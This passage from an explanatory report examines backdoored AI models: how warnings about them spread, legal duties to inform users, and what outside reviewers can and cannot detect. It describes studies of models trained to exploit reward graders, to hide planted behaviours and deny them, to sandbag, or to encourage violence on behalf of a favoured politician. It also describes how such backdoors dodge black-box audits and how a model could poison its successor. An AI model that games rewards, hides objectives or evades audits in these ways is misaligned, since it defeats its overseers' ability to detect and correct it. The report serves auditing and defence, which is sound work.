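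A component list records what is inside a product, so a company that keeps one for each product can search them all for a flawed component. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models and can record a model's hash, training data and ancestors. But Ajibode and colleagues write that component lists for AI are not yet widely adopted. A list also omits anything its author didn't know about. If the hobbyist who compressed the email model didn't name the original, a product maker can't list it.

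Machine-readable advisories could bring these records together. The Common Security Advisory Framework, one such format, lets a supplier mark each product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation, and customers' software can compare the advisory with their component lists. For the email model, the distributor could mark the original file as affected and known fine-tuned versions as under investigation. The advisory would still miss an unlabelled merged model, and a hobbyist who has abandoned a compressed copy is unlikely to publish an advisory for it.

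### The LAION-5B case

The nearest precedent for such a warning involved a dataset, LAION-5B, which lists the web addresses of about 5.85 billion images, with captions. The German nonprofit LAION released it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, which reported 3,226 entries in LAION's dataset that he suspected of pointing to child sexual abuse material. He chose which entries to check using LAION's own scores for how likely each image was to be unsafe. He used Microsoft's PhotoDNA service to compare the images' hashes with those of known illegal images, then looked for entries whose numerical descriptions were similar to the matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped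 verify the results, so the researchers did not have to view the images. The suspected entries made up about one in 1.8 million, but Thiel had not checked the whole dataset, so the true number could have been higher.

The researchers reported the addresses to the Canadian centre and to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, which could work to have the images taken down. LAION withdrew the dataset the same month, but people still had the copies they had already downloaded, and anyone who had also downloaded the images might now possess illegal material. Thiel advised people with copies to delete them or work with child protection organisations to clean them.

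In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of the dataset. LAION had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations and the Stanford researchers. It had not contacted everyone who still had the old dataset, but they could fix their own copies by deleting the entries that were missing from the new version.

Models already trained on the data had no such remedy, because nobody can delete an image's influence from a model's weights as they would delete a line from a list. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safety measures. Runway, which published Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024, about eight months later, and described this as a planned retirement of old research models. Other users had copies, and one re-uploaded it to Hugging Face under a different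 account.

Derivatives of a backdoored model are harder to identify than copies of LAION-5B, because fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its hash, while dataset entries keep the same web addresses when copied. But if the trigger is known, the owner of a derivative model can test whether the backdoor still works. Owners of models trained on LAION-5B had no comparable test for the influence of particular images.

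### Who has a legal duty to warn users

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most direct duty to inform users. It covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, and its reporting rules have applied since September 11, 2026, including to products already on the market. Under Article 14, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. If it doesn't do so in time, the authorities may inform users themselves.

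These duties apply only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability. If the reviewer has found a working trigger in the email model but nobody has evidence of its use, the distributor doesn't have to warn anyone under this rule. The same article has a separate rule for severe security incidents, which might apply if an attacker broke into a company's systems and poisoned its training data.

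Free open-weight models fall largely outside the Act, which applies only to products supplied as part of a commercial activity. It doesn't cover free, open-source software that its maker doesn't earn money from, so a hobbyist who uploads a compressed model for free has no duty to warn its users. It is harder to say whether the Act covers a large company that releases a free model to attract customers to its paid services. The Act also defines software as "computer code" and doesn't mention model weights, so it is unclear whether a weight file alone counts as software.

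The Act is clearer about a company that sells an email program containing the model. The program is a product, and the company is responsible for it even if the model was free. A service that customers use only through a website is generally outside the Act, although other EU cybersecurity rules may apply. From December 2027, manufacturers must also list their products' main software components and report any vulnerability they find in a component to whoever maintains it.

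Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them up-to-date documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations. A known backdoor is arguably a limitation, but the article doesn't require developers to send out an urgent warning. The article exempts models released under a free and open-source licence if their weights and information about their architecture and use are public. This exemption doesn't cover the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and it probably doesn't cover models whose licences restrict who may use them, such as Meta's Llama models.

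Developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 73 requires the same of providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and Longpre and colleagues cite it as an early example of mandatory incident reporting. These reports don't go to users, but Article 20 requires a provider of a high-risk system to inform the organisations using it when the provider corrects or withdraws a system that breaks the rules. That could cover a hiring tool built on a backdoored model, but not the free model itself.

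### What to do on receiving a warning

A company that receives a warning about the email model should first limit what the model can do. It can stop the model from sending messages outside the company, or require an employee to approve each one. Either measure works even if the warning leaves out the trigger phrase, and also protects against variations of the phrase. The company should then search its records of sent messages for signs that someone has already used the backdoor.

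If the company knows the trigger phrase, it can filter that phrase out. The filter has to check everything the model reads, because an attacker could put the phrase in an incoming email or an attachment. It may still miss approximate triggers, such as the fragments that activated some of the backdoors in Microsoft's tests. The company can reduce this risk by testing variations of the phrase and also blocking the planted action.

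Replacing the model is the most reliable solution, as long as the new model isn't built on the same backdoored base model. But replacement can take months, as DoorDash's estimate suggests, so a company may need the other protections in the meantime.

A company that wants to keep its own fine-tuned or compressed version should test that exact file. If the backdoor still works on 40% of prompts, as in *MetaBackdoor*, ten trials have a 99% chance of revealing it. If it works on only 2%, the company needs about 150 trials for a 95% chance. It should repeat the test after any further fine-tuning, compression or merging.

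## What an unaffiliated reviewer cannot see or do

A model's developer has the most evidence about whether it contains a backdoor, but might have planted one or might prefer not to announce it. Users therefore depend partly on outsiders, who usually see much less of the evidence, to find and disclose backdoors.

### Degrees of independence

An in-house reviewer works for the company that made the model. A contracted reviewer works for another organisation but tests the model under an agreement with the company. An unaffiliated reviewer has no agreement beyond the terms that every user accepts.

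An access agreement lets a reviewer see more of a model but can restrict what they publish. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Reviewers with such agreements also tend to focus on the company's own claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as tests that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. An unaffiliated reviewer can start from a user's complaint instead.

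An unaffiliated reviewer isn't necessarily neutral. CrowdStrike and Hirundo had no apparent tie to the Chinese companies whose models they tested, but alarming results help both of them sell their products.

### Will outsiders find the backdoors in an open model?

It is tempting to think that releasing a model openly solves the problem, because with enough people looking, someone will find any backdoor. For that to be true, five other things have to be true:

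1. Outsiders have the evidence that would reveal a backdoor.
2. They have the means to examine it.
3. They have the right to look.
4. They have a reason to look at this particular model.
5. Someone who can protect users will act on what they find.

An open release provides the weights, which is a lot of evidence, but usually not the training data or training records.

### What reviewers find with different kinds of access

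Anthropic tested how much access matters in a game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). One group of researchers trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to give answers that the automated graders used in training would score highly, even if that meant exploiting the graders' faults. Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, had up to three days to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send inputs and read the answers, failed.

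The result suggests that access helps, but only one team lacked it, so skill or luck could also explain that team's failure. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the game doesn't show how they would have done with only the weights, which is all that most reviewers of open-weight models have. Unlike a backdoor, the objective also affected many ordinary answers.

Casper and colleagues had argued for giving auditors more access a year earlier. They pointed out that auditors have trouble guessing the right input, and that a company that knows their tests can change the model's answers to those tests without fixing anything else. A black-box tester also can't separate the model from the filters around it. If a filter blocks a planted answer, the tester may conclude that the model is clean, although the same model would misbehave in a product without the filter.

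*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the necessary minimum, arguing that its results reflect how the system would behave in practice and that it avoids some of the risks of giving outsiders more access. This is a good argument for running the model as well as reading its weights, but running it won't reveal a backdoor if the tester never types the trigger.

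For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. When the agent could only chat with a model, one of its guesses was right 35.5% of the time.

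The best tool, a black-box one, raised the success rate to 58.0%. A second language model wrote many varied openings, and the suspect model continued them as plain text, without the chat template. Tools that read or changed the model's activations did worse, and one that was supposed to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%. The agent often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

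This doesn't show that weights are useless for finding backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test comparing a model with its parent, a method that worked well in other studies. Some of the behaviours they planted, such as flattery, also appeared in ordinary conversation. The agent also knew that every model had a planted behaviour, whereas a real reviewer must be able to recognise a clean model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which concerns models that hide their abilities, set a stricter standard. To win outright, the investigators had to be at least 90% confident that each guilty model was hiding its abilities and no more than 50% confident that any innocent one was, and a referee had to find their evidence clear enough.

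The best tool in *AuditBench* may be unavailable to someone testing a commercial service, because services often accept only ordinary messages. A reviewer with the weights can remove the chat template. The term "black-box" therefore covers quite different levels of access.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested something closer to a backdoor. They trained Qwen models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and was considering violence or sabotage that would help this politician, the models encouraged it about 70% of the time. They almost never did so when it would help a different politician.

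They then tried five black-box techniques, including direct questions and making the model write the user's side of the conversation. The table shows the results for the three main models, with 30 answers from each model for each technique.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances that activate this loyalty | 0% |
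| The politician it favours | 17% |

Knowing when the loyalty appeared was no help without knowing whom it favoured. An unaffiliated reviewer would normally know neither.

The backdoor was easier to detect from the training data. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. The highest-rated conversations included poisoned ones even when only about 3% of the data was poisoned, though there were more false alarms. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain about three poisoned conversations. Poisoned documents can be far rarer in pretraining data, where a sample of the same size would almost certainly contain none.

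Missing evidence limits an unaffiliated reviewer more than a lack of tools or hardware. Anyone with a suitable computer can run a small open model, and some detectors are free. But a very large model needs expensive hardware, and the published tests of most detectors used models much smaller than DeepSeek-R1. Even a reviewer with every file and unlimited time could miss the cryptographically hidden backdoors described earlier.

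### Whether everyone gets the same model

A reviewer testing a hosted service has no file to hash, only the name the company gives the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a provider that advertises one model, such as Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but answers with another. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, a model from a different family or a fine-tuned variant. The provider may do this to save money or by mistake, so a difference isn't evidence of sabotage. An auditor has to detect the substitution without accusing honest providers, even if the provider takes countermeasures.

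Different answers don't prove that a provider has substituted another model, because honest providers also get different answers from the same model when they choose different settings and system instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for this by measuring how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. A change of settings shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that remain unusual whatever the settings. The evaluation used 143,955 answers from real services, including 26 honest services running open models from Alibaba and Google.

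Replacing only some of the answers is harder to detect, since no single answer reveals it. Suppose a service sends 10% of requests to a backdoored model at random. If a reviewer already knows the trigger and it always works on that model, they need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of reaching the model. The service might instead choose by customer. If it gives the backdoored model to one account in 1,000, a reviewer with one account has a 0.1% chance of being included, however many prompts they send. With 100 accounts, the chance is only 9.5%.

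Substitution tests can also miss backdoors because they detect differences in how a model writes, and a backdoored variant may write almost identically to the original until someone uses the trigger. On ordinary conversations, the next-token probabilities of Lamerton and Roger's models barely differed from those of the originals. A test loose enough to pass models with legitimate changes of settings might well pass such a model too. The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising an answer is, and nobody outside the company has one if the weights are secret.

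### The right to look

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer needs little permission, although the licence may restrict some uses. Testing a hosted service carries more legal risk. Terms of service commonly forbid users to reverse engineer a model or get around its safeguards, and a search for triggers can look like either. The company can also end the test without suing, by closing the reviewer's account.

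The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer misuse law, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles. A federal court in Washington, D.C. held that breaking a website's terms in this way would not by itself be a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a study of bias may not count as security research.

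Copyright law is a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years on the Copyright Office's advice. The October 2024 round kept an exemption for good-faith security research but rejected a proposed one for research on bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office thought the problems researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. The next round is due in October 2027, so bias research will have no exemption of its own until then at the earliest.

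A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow certain rules. It protects them only from the company that makes it, and often only for the problems that the company's disclosure policy covers. Piao and colleagues found that most AI companies' policies don't mention AI vulnerabilities. A reviewer who suspects a backdoor in a hosted model should therefore get written permission, or at least legal advice, before running thousands of unusual prompts. The drawback of asking for permission is that the company learns who is testing and roughly when.

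### A reason to look

If 1,000 skilled reviewers each examined five models a year, chosen at random from the two million on Hugging Face, a given model would have about a 0.25% chance of being examined that year. In practice, reviewers concentrate on famous models, so those are more likely to be examined, while almost nobody examines a compressed copy from an unknown account.

People can inspect an open model for backdoors, but its openness doesn't make anyone responsible for doing so. A reviewer who finds something gets publicity, while one who searches for a month and finds no backdoor usually gets nothing. Each company that uses the model also has reason to hope that another company will pay for the search.

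### Getting someone to act

A reviewer who finds a backdoor has no customer list, so they can't contact the people at risk. They also can't order anyone to retrain a model, withdraw a file or search a training set. FLARE-AI can deliver the reviewer's report, but the recipients decide what to do with it.

The reviewer can still publish findings. The facial analysis companies named in *Gender Shades* released better versions within months, although no law required it. Publishing works best on a company with a reputation to protect, and badly on an anonymous account created to upload one malicious model.

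### Freedom to publish and choose targets

Lack of a contract is also an advantage. Buolamwini and Gebru chose which companies to test and named them without needing anyone's approval.

Unaffiliated reviewers can also publish the whole test, so that others can repeat it and find mistakes. They still have to decide how much warning to give. For example, in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, promises developers advance notice of serious flaws where this is likely to reduce harm, but reserves the freedom to publish. The policy defines a security vulnerability as something for which a specific, feasible technical fix exists. A backdoor that only retraining could remove might not fit that definition, even though it could be at least as dangerous as one that does.

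### METR's access at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, two leading companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "employee-like access" and said they would help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Access to the training pipeline matters for backdoors because poisoned data enters there.

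Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team's six members can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied equipment and office space but kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

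METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, states that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

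A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Gyges had argued in September, before the team started, that METR couldn't be a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR's openness about the redactions is some evidence that it is willing to say awkward things, but it doesn't resolve the objection about authority, because Anthropic gave the access voluntarily.

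### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Their tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic, and none focuses mainly on looking for planted triggers. The table is based on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

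| Assessor | Task | Evidence it can examine | Possible use in finding backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers | Selected models, checkpoints and training data | Tracing a suspicious behaviour to the data that taught it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring records | Finding when a behaviour appeared during that run |
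| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training | The model's internal activity | Spotting unusual internal responses |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A few models, their raw reasoning and selected test results | Checking whether those tests would notice a backdoor |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that tests of a finished model come too late to catch some problems. For example, a model might try to poison its successor while its developer is still using it internally. Checkpoints and training data would help an evaluator investigate that, but a reviewer who downloads the finished weights has neither.

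In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the access fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

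If an assessor found a backdoor, restrictions on publishing would affect what it could report. OpenAI can ask for delays and for redactions of confidential information, but it can't demand that Apollo Research redact a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. If an employee told Apollo that a contractor had supplied poisoned examples, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it some other way. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal.

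Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so if it found a backdoor in an unreleased model, people with authority over the company would learn about it but the public would not. OpenAI also approves Transluce's embedded staff and decides on requests for more access, although Transluce takes no payment and will report what OpenAI refused.

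A delay would do less harm for a hosted model than for an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI could replace a hosted model for every customer before anyone published the trigger.

Redacting the evidence about training data would hardly weaken a report that included a working trigger, because anyone with access to the model could test the trigger. Redaction matters more for a finding that a model has no known backdoor, because readers need to know which data, checkpoints and tests it was based on to judge it. If the company redacts those details, outsiders have to trust the evaluator.

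Neither company's programme covers the Chinese open-weight models that Airbnb and DoorDash use, or the compressed copies that strangers upload. An unaffiliated reviewer may be the only outsider who examines those. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face, the main model repository, about it becoming an evaluator. That would give Hugging Face's staff experience of examining a model with its developer's help, but they would still have only the uploaded files for most of the models on their own site.
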